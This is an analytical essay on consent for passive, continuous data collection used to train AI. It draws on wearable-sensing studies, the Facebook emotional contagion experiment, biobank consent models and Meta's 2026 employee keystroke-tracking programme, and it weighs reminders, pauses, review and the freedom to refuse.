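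Even when data stop arriving, the reason can be unclear. After 43 weeks, only 47.7% of participants were still supplying data from their phones' sensors, fewer than were answering surveys. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the app drained batteries and used up data allowances, which may have led some people to switch it off. Some brands of phone may also have restricted how long the app could run. A gap in the record could therefore mean that someone had withdrawn, had switched the app off to save battery, or had a phone that restricted it.

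Zhang and colleagues see it as an advantage that the wristband keeps collecting data from people who can't keep answering questions, and this is a real benefit for studying depression. But the surveys also regularly reminded participants that the study existed, and someone who ignores the surveys no longer gets that reminder. When a participant stops answering, the researchers have good reason to ask whether she still wants to send the rest of her data.

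### Events nobody expected, and people nobody wanted to tell

People who remember that they are enrolled still can't know what the sensors will pick up. For *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology* (2024), Hurley, Sonig and colleagues interviewed 66 adolescents, their caregivers, clinicians and developers about using sensors and AI to detect patients' emotions and behaviour. One clinician who also develops such tools imagined a patient going through something stressful, and said that at the time of consent "you don't yet know" what you are agreeing to have recorded.

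A caregiver gave the example of an argument with her husband the night before, which she might not want to tell anyone about. She objected that a device able to detect her emotions would reveal the argument without letting her decide whether to mention it. She could surely have predicted on the first day that they would argue at some point in a year, so better forecasting would not meet her objection, but a chance to withhold that evening's data afterwards might.

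People's comfort with sharing data also depends on who receives it. Nicholas, Shilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives on Sharing*, surveyed 211 people who had joined a six-week phone-sensing study. The table gives the percentage who were comfortable with an app sharing each type of data, including those who said it wouldn't matter to them.

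| Type of data | With their doctor | With their electronic health record | With family members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 89.1 | 86.7 | 64.0 |
| Mood | 82.0 | 71.6 | 51.2 |
| Physical activity | 76.8 | 72.0 | 51.7 |
| Social activity | 73.0 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Calls and texts (numbers only) | 64.0 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| Location | 57.8 | 49.8 | 46.0 |

Respondents viewed sharing data with a doctor differently from sharing it with a health record, although both belong to the health system. Nicholas and colleagues suggest that people trust a doctor they know more than a system that unknown people might read. The survey didn't cover companies that train AI, and its respondents had already agreed to let researchers track their phones, so the general public may well be less comfortable sharing data. Still, a single button that covers "your data" and "our partners" hides distinctions that many of these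 respondents cared about.

People's actual choices about which data to share can be hard to guess. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Smartphone and Wearable Assessment Protocol for Adolescents* (2026), a study of teenagers with depression, 87% of the 38 participants who could let the app collect selfies did so, but only about a quarter of those offered a typing sensor switched it on. Many people would have expected selfies to be more sensitive. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because several participants turned the typing sensor off again when it interfered with their typing. The researchers learned what the teenagers would accept only by offering the choices separately. Jacobson and colleagues point out that letting people leave out whole streams of data may make a model's predictions less accurate.

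For *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (2025), Eisner, Ball and colleagues interviewed 58 people with psychosis in Britain about a proposed system that would warn of a relapse. Seven people strongly disliked the idea, and one compared it to wearing "a wire", while 25 had few concerns. Several wanted to choose which data to share, and some wanted to be able to pause the recording, such as during a sensitive medical appointment. Asked how often they would like to reconfirm their consent, participants most often said every month.

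If the earpiece's wearer had to reconfirm consent monthly, they would decide twelve times a year instead of once. These interviewees were imagining a system that would report to their clinicians, so headphone buyers might prefer a different interval. But if patients who stand to benefit from the monitoring would choose to be asked every month, few people could call an occasional question from the maker excessive.

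### Letting people look before they share

Researchers who use wearable cameras address the caregiver's complaint by letting wearers stop the camera at any time and later delete pictures they don't want researchers to see. The cameras take a picture about every 20 seconds, according to *Objective and subjective measurement of sedentary behavior in human adults*. That is about 2,160 pictures in a twelve-hour day, and some will show a bank statement or a bathroom. In *Developing a Method to Test the Validity of 24 Hour Time Use*, an Oxford study, participants could view and delete any or all of their images before the research team looked at them.

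This lets people decide after the event, when they know what the camera recorded. They still consent to the recording in advance, but they don't have to predict which moments of the week they will want to keep private.

Audio researchers also let participants review and delete their recordings. In *Real-Life Language Use Across Different Interlocutors*, the researchers told participants beforehand that the device would record without their awareness, and that they could review every recording before anyone else listened. Manson and Robbins gave their students headphones and suggested using their diaries of the three days to find the moments that worried them. On average the students deleted 1.1% of their clips. At least half deleted nothing, and one deleted 17.6%.

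So researchers can let people delete recordings without losing much data. The right to delete may matter a great deal to a few people, as it presumably did to the student who removed so many clips. But low deletion rates don't prove that everyone was content with what remained. Three days of recording produce about 260 clips, or a little over two hours of sound, and some students may not have listened to them all.

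Reviewing the recordings also does nothing for the other people in them. *Objective and subjective measurement of sedentary behavior in human adults* describes their consent as a harder problem, particularly for those who live with the wearer. The earpiece's maker would face the same problem, because the device's log of what the wearer heard might include her sister's voice.

Brain recordings are much harder to review than photographs. An EEG trace is a set of wavy lines, and the wearer could not tell by looking at it whether she had been on a call from her oncologist or listening to a weather forecast. Nobody could review 105 million readings a year anyway.

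The wearer could, however, delete data by time. McDuff and colleagues let participants delete any period by giving its start and end times, and this would work even for a signal that nobody can read. If she had a painful conversation on Tuesday at three, she could delete that hour without knowing what her brain activity revealed about it, but she would have to remember that the earpiece had been recording.

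The maker could also show her its conclusions, for example that she disliked an answer from the assistant at 2.32. She could delete any she didn't want to share, but the list would contain only what the maker can infer today. One clinician whom Hurley and colleagues interviewed thought that current neural data reveal too little to need extreme privacy, but that in ten years someone with a month of recordings might work out what a person had been doing throughout that month.

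Reviewing the conclusions would therefore protect the wearer only if the maker then deleted the raw signal and kept nothing she hadn't seen. She would also have to review them before the training, because *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* (2026) warns that a person's data may be difficult to remove afterwards. If the maker waited a week before training on each week's recordings, the wearer would have time to remember the call and delete the recording.

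### Reminders and natural behaviour

Researchers have a scientific reason to want participants to forget about the sensors. Jacobson and colleagues warn that close monitoring may change people's responses and make the data less valid.

Several people interviewed by Eisner and colleagues expected monitoring to change their behavior. One imagined a patient getting up earlier, walking further and seeing more people to impress a psychiatrist. Another, who worked from home, thought constant sharing would create pressure to go out in the evening just so the data showed it. An adolescent told Hurley and colleagues that she might start acting for the devices and might end up hiding feelings even from herself. A caregiver feared that monitoring would add to her child's anxiety.

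The earpiece's maker has a similar reason to avoid reminders. A wearer who remembers that her irritation trains a chatbot may try to be more patient with it, or save certain subjects for when the earpiece is in its case. The maker would then be training its model on how people react when they know their reactions are used for training. It would also lose customers who decided to stop after being reminded.

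Manson and Robbins's badge offers some evidence about the size of the effect. It was 5.5 centimetres across and read "This conversation may be recorded", because California law requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to its recording. The researchers compared their students with 96 others who had worn the recorder without a badge in an earlier study. Those with the badge said the recorder changed their behaviour slightly less than the earlier group did, with an average rating of 1.4 out of 5 against about 1.6. They mentioned the study in 1.9% of their recorded conversations, compared with about 1.3% in the earlier group.

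The comparison is rough because about ten years separated the two studies and only the later group was paid. The students also judged their own behaviour, and strangers who disliked the badge may have kept away. The volunteers scored lower than other students at the same university on a personality scale that includes anxiety. The result makes it less likely that any visible reminder ruins the data, but it can't show that a reminder has no effect over a year.

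The design of the recorder suggests a way to reduce the conflict. Participants knew that it recorded some of the time, but the researchers locked the screen so that participants couldn't tell when. This let participants remain informed about the recording without having to think about each clip. The earpiece's maker could likewise send a message once a month and discard the recordings from the following hour. The wearer uses the earpiece for about 243 hours a month, so the maker would lose less than half a percent of its data.

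Some wearers might behave differently for much longer than an hour. This could be self-consciousness, since people who happily agree to be photographed still stiffen in front of the camera. But if a wearer keeps guarding her reactions for weeks, she may not really accept the recording, and the maker may have been getting natural data only because she had forgotten she was being recorded. A researcher could then hardly claim that she was still giving those data willingly.

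How guarded people are depends on who will see their data, as well as on reminders that it is being collected. Eisner and colleagues' interviewees mostly feared being judged by clinicians who had power over their care. If that fear is what makes people guarded, researchers could ease it by restricting who sees the data, and would have less reason to hope that participants forget about the collection.

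### The Facebook experiment

A company can avoid the conflict between reminders and natural behaviour by never telling people about the study. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 of its users from 11 to 18 January 2012. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the study.

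Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of their friends' posts. For one group in the experiment, software left out some of the posts that contained positive words, and for another it left out some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the user viewed the feed, depending on the user's ID number. For two control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random. It then counted the emotional words in the more than three million posts that users wrote.

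Users who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock concluded that emotions spread through social networks without people being aware of it. The effects were tiny, and word counts measure feelings only indirectly.

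The researchers argued that the work complied with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, and that this acceptance amounted to informed consent. But someone who had joined Facebook years earlier could not have known that the company would one day hide her friends' good news to see whether she became gloomier. She had no chance to refuse, because she didn't know about the experiment.

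According to Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, the outcry that followed centred on two complaints, that participants had consented to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study. In July 2014 the journal that had published the paper, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, printed an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Verma. He defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices "were not fully consistent" with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

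*Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* sets out the researchers' defence of the Facebook experiment. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, only a small share of content was hidden, no human read anyone's posts, and Facebook filters the News Feed all the time anyway. Most of these points concern harm and privacy, but even a harmless act can need permission. The point about filtering is stronger, because it is odd to demand consent for one week's changes to a feed that Facebook changes constantly. But users could reasonably expect Facebook to filter for posts they would want to see, and the experiment filtered posts to test the effect on their emotions.

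Scholars still disagree about the experiment. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer, who thinks it was acceptable and wants more like it, and Recuber, who disagrees. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics* (2025) still uses it as an example of missing consent. Verma described consent and opting out as best practice "in most instances", which leaves room for exceptions. An ethics committee might have judged that so mild an experiment qualified as an exception, but no committee made that judgement.

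Cornell's review board had decided that the experiment did not fall under its programme, because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Verma noted that the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, did not bind Facebook as a private company when it collected the data. An earpiece maker that plays provoking remarks to its customers and trains its assistant on their brain responses could also call its purposes internal, though a university laboratory would have to ask its ethics committee before doing the same to twenty volunteers.

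## Does asking again and again solve the problem?

Facebook relied on terms that many of its users had accepted years before the experiment. It could have asked them again before running it, and the earpiece's maker could ask its customers again whenever its plans changed. Medical researchers have argued since the 1990s about how often to ask for consent from donors to biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for studies that nobody has planned yet.

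### Five kinds of consent

Suppose a man of 45 gives blood to a biobank. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that researchers may use stored samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, for decades. The biobank has to decide how much to ask him and when.

Under specific consent, researchers describe each project to a donor and use his blood only if he agrees. He always knows what he is permitting, but he could get several requests a week for the rest of his life. Each project also loses donors who have moved house or don't reply, which can bias its results.

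Under broad consent, a biobank donor agrees once to a range of future research. The biobank tells him what kinds of research it allows, how it protects his data and who will decide on later projects. An ethics committee then usually reviews each project, and he may never hear about any of them.

With tiered consent he also agrees once, but he can tick some boxes and leave others blank. He might allow only cancer research, or let universities but not drug companies use his blood.

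Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, describe a website or app that keeps the man informed about research on his sample and lets him change his mind. He can agree broadly, ask for a request before each project, or set different rules for different kinds of research. He can refuse one kind of research without leaving the biobank, and he can stop all contact for a while, for instance if he falls ill. Software encrypts his choices together with his data, so a laboratory that receives the data also receives the limits on its use.

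Meta-consent lets people choose how a biobank asks for their consent. The version that Ploug and Holm (2017) tested in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* gives them four options for each type of data and each type of research: a request every time, consent to broad categories, permission for everything, or refusal of everything. Someone might let public researchers use their health records freely but want a request whenever a company is involved. People can change these settings at any time, and the system should remind them periodically to review their choices.

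Ploug and Holm want to prevent what they call routinisation, in which people who get too many requests start to agree or refuse out of habit. Consent given out of habit no longer protects people. Other writers call a similar problem consent fatigue.

The term "dynamic consent" causes some confusion. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) uses it for the online platform, and uses "dynamic specific consent" for a rule that researchers must ask people for consent to every study. Kaye and colleagues propose the platform, which people can use to give broad consent, but some of their critics attack the rule instead.

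### What people do with the choice

Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danish adults to set their preferences in a smartphone app. Only 221 did so, typically in under four and a half minutes. Of these, 62% wanted to be asked every time about private commercial research, compared with 30% for public research. The app estimated how many requests their choices would bring, but participants never received those requests. The results still suggest that many people would want a company to ask before using their data, even if they would let a university go ahead.

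The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS), in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. Participants agree to research in broad areas such as heart disease, and can change several other choices online or by telephone, including whether the researchers may share their data and what happens to the data after they die. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 people joined between 2011 and 2018, and that 22 of them, about one in 600, changed a choice in that time.

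The median change came 18 days after the person first consented, although the latest came after more than five and a half years. Many of the changes therefore look like second thoughts about a recent decision rather than changes in values over the years. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows and shares more data. They also found in a survey that participants valued being able to change their choices. People can value this option without ever using it, but it is only useful to those who remember that it exists.

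Australian researchers tested a web application called CTRL on people in a study of inherited heart conditions. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15.5% of people who heard about the application when they joined the study registered at that stage, as did 11.8% of those invited later. Altogether, 91 of the 579 people invited registered. Most of those whose visits the researchers could trace (78%) logged in only once, and nobody returned to change a choice in more than two years. Nine people left every answer on "Not Sure", so the researchers had to contact them.

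Fifty-eight people used CTRL to request a notification whenever the researchers shared their data. The researchers had emailed 50 of them by the time of the report, and none logged back in. Because the email didn't require an answer, the researchers can't tell whether these people read it and were content or deleted it unread.

One person who had declined to use CTRL registered 11 months later, two days after receiving a genetic test result. A single case proves little, but it fits the plausible idea that people attend to consent after something important happens to them.

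CTRL's users did make varied choices on their first visit. 82% let universities use their data, but only 45% let commercial organisations use it. The platform was therefore useful mainly because it asked separate questions at the start, which a tiered paper form could also have done. Haas and colleagues found no difference between users and non-users in satisfaction, trust, regret or knowledge, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

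RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, is a more encouraging example. Teare, Hogg and colleagues (2017) explain in *The RUDY study* that when the researchers add a new part, they email participants and set the new option to "no" until each participant chooses otherwise. When they wanted to recruit healthy relatives and link family members' data, they finished asking for consent again within two weeks, and they estimate that letters would have taken about six months.

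RUDY's participants have unusually good reasons to pay attention. Many have met doctors who had never seen their disease, and they record their health information in the same online system, with questionnaires every six months. By January 2017, 566 people had completed 5,461 questionnaires. A buyer of headphones has much less reason to visit a consent page and is more likely to behave like the people invited to use CTRL.

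An earpiece maker therefore couldn't cite unchanged settings as proof that its customers still agreed. It would need to know that they had looked at the settings page, or at least remembered what it was for.

### Is it wrong to take part passively?

Some supporters of dynamic consent object that broad consent turns participants into passive sources of material. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, deny that passive participation is an ethical problem in itself. They think broad consent is still a good solution for long-term biobanks if they adopt some of the newer ways of keeping people informed.

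One of their worries about dynamic consent is that regular personal messages from a biobank could encourage the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for care meant to benefit them. Another is that it leaves each participant to judge whether a project is ethical, which is a committee's job. Pär Segerdahl, who summarises their paper on The Ethics Blog, imagines hundreds of thousands of people spending the rest of their lives checking plans for samples they gave decades ago, while researchers come and go as they please.

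Kaye and colleagues reply that nobody has to do this. A participant can give broad consent, turn off the updates and become more involved later if she wants to. This is a good answer to the charge that dynamic consent forces people to take part actively, but it means dynamic consent can't guarantee anyone's awareness, because a participant who has turned off the updates may forget the biobank as completely as one who signed a paper form.

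Mikkelsen and colleagues defend broad consent because they see the main risk to donors as a leak of personal information, which depends more on how the biobank protects data than on what any one study investigates. Telling donors the details of each study would therefore do little to protect them. Mikkelsen and colleagues still want strong ethical review and continuing communication, because donors may also object to what researchers do. Wiertz and Boldt give these objections more weight, since self-determination includes deciding which purposes to support. The earpiece's wearer might be confident that nobody will steal her recordings and still not want to help build a chatbot.

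Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, make the most sustained case that asking people to consent to each study respects their autonomy no better than asking for broad consent. They argue that if broad consent were too uninformed to be valid, researchers would have to turn away a donor who wanted to give it, overriding her wishes in the name of her autonomy. They add that researchers can tell people about each study without asking permission each time. A donor could agree broadly, receive news of every project and leave if she disliked one.

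Bruns and Winkler also consider the claim that dynamic consent gives people more control. They imagine Melvin, who lets researchers use his genetic data in study A but not in study B. He may have decided on a whim, pressed "Reject" by accident or been swayed by an unconscious bias against the woman leading study B. They argue that such choices aren't autonomous, and that respect for autonomy doesn't require researchers to act on them.

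Their first argument works against a ban on broad consent, but Kaye and colleagues permit broad consent. The Melvin argument is weaker. Bruns and Winkler would let donors withdraw from a biobank at any time, so Melvin could withdraw from everything as thoughtlessly as he rejected study B. If researchers must respect a careless withdrawal from the whole biobank, it is hard to see why a careless refusal of one study should count for less. Surgeons, likewise, must respect a patient's refusal of an operation even when the reason is silly.

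Bruns and Winkler make a better point, that people can't change a whole practice by controlling only their own data. Someone who wants medicine to take women's diseases more seriously can't achieve this by deciding which studies may use her own blood. Similarly, a wearer who thinks companies shouldn't build AI from people's feelings objects to the use of everyone's recordings. A better settings page would let her withhold her own, but companies could still use other people's.

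### Who should set the terms?

In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) think the debate has neglected who should design the choices. They accept that people must be free to join a study or stay out, and to withdraw under terms set in advance. But they argue that researchers and those who govern research should decide how a study works and what choices it offers, because these groups have the expertise and because good research benefits future patients.

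Sheehan and colleagues think research on whole populations is more like taking a flight than ordering in a sandwich shop. Passengers choose whether to fly, but they can't change the destination once the plane is taxiing. Customers in a sandwich shop can choose the fillings because the shop exists to satisfy their tastes.

They also point out that people often hand over decisions without losing their autonomy, as when they ask a friend to order for them in a restaurant. Someone who delegates a choice needs different information than she would if she made it herself. She needs to know how the other person will choose, and with what values and goals.

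This is a strong defence of a well-run biobank, but it gives little support to the earpiece's maker. Sheehan and colleagues want independent, open governing bodies that include patient representatives. The maker has no such body, and its customers bought a consumer product, so it is more like the sandwich shop. The comparison with a flight also fails, because the maker can stop recording one customer without endangering the others.

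Neil Manson, who wrote *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* with O'Neill, asks whether a biobank wrongs people by offering only one kind of consent. In *The biobank consent debate* (2019), he imagines someone who asks to borrow a camera for a long trip and warns the owner that he won't be able to call her before using it. She may dislike these terms, but the borrower doesn't wrong her by proposing them, because she can refuse to lend the camera. Manson concludes that biobanks have no duty to offer meta-consent, which lets participants choose the kind of consent they give and would probably cost more to run. He adds that even instant messages don't help when people fail to reply. If 30,000 participants have chosen to be asked each time, researchers can't use a sample until its donor replies.

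Ploug and Holm replied that broad consent goes out of date. In *The case against metaconsent*, Manson objected that this made their own position worse, since broad consent is one of the options they offer. Ploug and Holm maintain in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* that changes in methods, purposes, types of data and governance create a real problem that a national consent platform would solve. Their reminders partly answer Manson, because they give people who chose broad consent regular chances to renew it. But this depends on people responding to the reminders, and few people in the CTRL study looked at their choices more than once.

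Manson is probably right that a fair offer can have fixed terms, but the earpiece's maker, unlike his borrower, can easily get in touch.

### From a stored sample to a live signal

A blood sample changes little after the donor gives it, and it won't reveal later events in his life, such as a quarrel with his wife. The biobank models were therefore designed to control what researchers do with material they already have. The maker can also find new uses for the wearer's recordings, but it collects new material every day, so she needs some control over what the maker records as well as how it uses it.

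Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*, a review that covers wristbands and other devices worn all day, that asking about each recording is not an option. Suppose the earpiece's maker instead asks the wearer once an hour whether it may continue, and she takes 20 seconds to read and answer. Over 2,920 hours a year, this would take her about 16 hours. A daily question would take about two hours a year and a monthly one four minutes.

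Sixteen hours is two working days, and interruptions burden people beyond the seconds they spend answering. Even daily questions would add up if other companies adopted them. If ten products each asked a user once a day, she would spend about 20 hours a year answering requests for permission.

The quality of her answers would also suffer. After a few weeks of hourly questions, she would probably press "yes" without reading. If each press took one second, the questions would take her only 49 minutes a year, but the maker would learn from the 2,920 presses only that she wanted the message to go away. It might still present them as well-documented consent.

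Frequent messages can also distress people. Eversdijk and colleagues note that notifications from a health device may remind patients of their illness and make some anxious, so some may prefer monitoring that is "out of sight, out of mind". That preference makes sense for a device that exists to save the wearer's life, but less sense for recordings that mainly benefit a company.

### Lights, pauses and delays

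The maker's alternatives to asking on a schedule differ in whether they make the wearer aware of the recording and whether they give her any control over it.

| Design | Does it restore awareness? | Does it restore control? |
|---|---|---|
| Question on a schedule | Yes, until answering becomes a habit | Yes, while she still reads it |
| Question about each new purpose | Yes, but only when the purpose changes | Yes, over new uses |
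| Recording light | Yes, if she can see it | No |
| Pause button | No | Yes, if she remembers to press it |
| Delayed upload with review | Yes, when she reviews | Yes, over what has already happened |
| Software that follows her rules | No | Yes, in the cases her rules cover |
| Software that guesses her answer | No | No |

A question about a new purpose gives her something new to decide, so she is less likely to answer it out of habit. If the maker wanted to screen its recordings for depression, it could explain the plan, set the option to "no" by default, as RUDY does, and wait for her answer. But somebody has to decide what counts as new. Sheehan and colleagues note that researchers already have to judge whether a project falls within the original consent, and a company would be tempted to treat depression screening as an ordinary product improvement. A maker that never changed its purpose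 would also never have to ask again, so its customers could forget about the recording completely.

A recording light on an earpiece is a poor reminder for the wearer, because she can't see it while the earpiece is in her ear. It might help people around her notice that something is recording. To remind the wearer, the maker would need an icon on her phone or an occasional sound, and she would probably stop noticing either within weeks.

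Eversdijk and colleagues suggest that people could pause a wearable or delete data after recording. Pausing works well for events the wearer can foresee, such as a medical appointment, but not for an unexpected call. The gap itself may also be revealing if she pauses the earpiece every Tuesday at three. Who loses from a pause depends on the device. A paused heart monitor can't call an ambulance, so its makers have a good reason to discourage pausing. If the earpiece keeps playing music while paused, only its maker loses anything.

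Delayed upload handles surprises better. The recordings stay on the wearer's own phone for a week, so she can delete any hour of them before the maker receives it. This protects her more than a delay before training, because in that case the maker already has the recordings.

If the phone uploads every recording she hasn't deleted, people who never review theirs will have no more control than before. If it uploads only what she has approved, the maker will lose most of its data. But if one customer in six approved uploads, roughly the share of people who registered with CTRL, a maker with 100,000 customers would still have more than 16,000 contributors, far more than the 59 people whose reactions Chang and colleagues used to train their reward models. The contributors might not be typical, though. Men made up 70% of the people who joined CTRL after a later invitation, compared with 54% of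 those who never joined. An assistant trained only on people who review their recordings may suit those people best.

The wearer could avoid this work by letting software answer for her. Wiertz and Boldt describe platforms that handle researchers' requests automatically according to each participant's stated preferences. For the earpiece, she might set rules such as "never record during phone calls" or "never use my recordings to study my health". Unlike a pause button, these would protect her even when she had forgotten she was wearing it. But Mikkelsen and colleagues warn that research seldom fits neatly into categories, and the same is true of product development. Her rule about health would not clearly cover a model that estimates how tired she is.

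More advanced software might predict how she would answer requests that her rules don't cover, but even an accurate prediction that she would consent is not consent. She could authorise the software to decide for her, as a diner lets a friend order. But the diner chose a friend who knows her tastes, and she sees the dish when it arrives. If the maker supplies the software, she is leaving the decision to the party that wants her feedback, and she may never find out what it accepted on her behalf. Software from an independent company would be safer, especially if it sent her a short monthly list of what it had accepted and refused.

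Whatever the maker chooses, it needs a rule for customers who don't respond. It could send a monthly message and stop recording for training after two go unanswered, while the music carries on. This would exclude some people who were happy to contribute and simply ignore messages. Those customers could choose a longer interval on day one, as meta-consent would allow. But if they could also choose "never ask me again", the maker would be back to relying on a single agreement from people who may have forgotten it. It could limit the interval to a year, which would take even the most impatient customer 20 seconds a year.

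## Who is free to refuse?

Asking the earpiece's wearer for consent each year protects her only if she can refuse without serious consequences. She bought the device for herself and can stop wearing it, so she seems free enough to refuse. She would be less free if her employer had issued it or if she needed it to hear.

### What makes refusal possible

Suppose the earpiece is a hearing aid, and the maker sells it only to people who let the company train a chatbot on their brain activity. The wearer understands the terms and remembers them every day. But if she refuses, she can't follow a conversation, so the maker can learn very little from her agreement about whether she accepts the training.

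To refuse freely, a hearing aid user needs an acceptable alternative, such as the same hearing aid with the training switched off, or a similar one from another company at a similar price. The alternative can be worse in some respects, as long as she could reasonably choose it. The maker also mustn't penalise her for choosing it, for example by giving her slower repairs or asking her again every morning until she gives in. Even without a written rule, an employer can penalise people just by remembering who refused.

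The hearing aid's terms also put two uses of her brain signals behind one consent button. The device might need the signals to work out which speaker she is listening to, but it doesn't need to train a chatbot on them. The maker is using her need for the first to get permission for the second. This matters less for ordinary headphones because she can buy another pair, unless every manufacturer adopts the same terms.

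An attractive offer differs from a threat, which leaves a person who refuses worse off than she was before, or than she had a right to be. If the maker takes $100 off a $499 earpiece for customers who allow training, the wearer may find the discount hard to turn down, but refusing leaves her no worse off than if the maker had never offered it. Whether the discount is really an offer therefore depends on what the earpiece would have cost without it. A maker that raises its price from $399 to $499 and then announces a $100 discount for allowing training is charging people $100 for refusing.

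A large enough discount might also tempt her to ignore the risks, though a clearer explanation or a waiting period might fix that. The discount might attract mostly people who are short of money, which would be unjust if they ended up supplying most of the recordings for a product that benefits everyone. Neither problem makes the offer coercive, since the maker didn't make anyone poor and withdrawing the offer would only leave people with fewer choices.

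### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would install software on their work computers to log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). It wanted the recordings to train AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. In a memo, Meta told employees that they could help just by doing their daily work.

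The recordings are behavioural signals. Meta wanted its agents to learn from them how people use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. It was not measuring anyone's emotions or, by its own account, working out which answers employees liked. But Meta collected the recordings passively, and Chang and colleagues used one of the same signals, mouse movements, to predict people's preferences.

One Meta employee asked whether they could opt out. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Others worried that the monitoring tool could watch them on Gmail, and he suggested they avoid checking personal email at work. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

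Meta still required employees to consent. heise's *After protests* reports that some repeatedly ignored the request, while others disabled the software in their device settings. Pressing "yes" may have satisfied a company procedure, but employees could hardly authorise something that Meta had said they couldn't refuse.

By late May, Reuters had seen internal documents showing that the tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. The tool used so much data that some employees used up a month's home internet allowance within days, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.

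In June, after more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request a full exemption, but the memo did not give the criteria, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. The grounds heise lists are handling sensitive content, fearing bandwidth problems at home and having little access to power while working in the field; they do not include simply not wanting to train an AI.

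The recording restarted by itself after each pause. An employee would have had to pause it 16 times to keep a whole eight-hour day out of the training data, while a colleague who didn't mind the recording needed to do nothing.

On 22 June Meta suspended the programme because anyone at the company could read sensitive data (The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) gives the date). The exposed material included private conversations and performance-related information, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee improperly accessed the data. In an interview filmed later that month, Bosworth said a researcher had put the data in the wrong place and that there had been no breach.

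Bosworth also said in the interview that Meta had widened the opt-outs "a couple of weeks" after the launch, and he called the result an "infinite pause". The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* quotes both remarks. Both are hard to reconcile with a pause Meta announced in June, which expired after half an hour.

According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the programme was still suspended in mid-September and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta had not cancelled the programme, but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company had not said whether it had already trained any models on the recordings.

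### Meta's defence

Meta argued that agents can't learn to use computers without real examples of people using them. It said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only to train the agents, not in performance reviews. Bosworth told employees that the project had completed a privacy review. In June the company added that it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed.

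A defender could also argue that Meta owned the laptops and was paying for the employees' time, and that many employers already monitor work computers for security. US federal law places few limits on this kind of monitoring. Meta also told employees about the recording in advance, and those who signed petitions and handed out flyers against the programme clearly remained aware of it, whereas the earpiece's wearer may not.

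The employees could refuse only by resigning, which few people would find acceptable in the middle of 8,000 layoffs. Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, doubts that anyone can really consent under those conditions.

Owning the laptop doesn't settle the matter either, because the recordings have a value to Meta beyond the work that employees did while it made them. Carolan cites the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, who uses the term "captured capital" for data that firms take from workers, involuntarily or under pressure, and use to automate their workplaces. An employer can reasonably ask an expert to write down what she knows, even though this may help to replace her. But she can see what she is handing over and try to bargain over it, which is harder when software collects it from everyone by default.

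Bosworth himself weakened the case for making everyone take part. He said Meta had been gathering too much of the same thing, and that variety matters far more than volume when training a model. If he was right, the company could have let many people refuse without making its agents much worse. It would still have needed people from different jobs, since recordings of engineers won't show how recruiters work, but it could have paid volunteers from each job.

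### The lawsuit over layoffs

In July 2026, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued the company. They allege that it chose people partly by using AI systems, keystroke and activity-monitoring data, and software-assisted performance rankings. They say the layoffs therefore fell disproportionately on people who had taken medical, parental or family leave, because employees can't build up activity scores while they are away. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*).

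According to HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, the complaint also alleges that a programme called the Model Capability Initiative captured messages and browser history, and in some cases voice, video and location.

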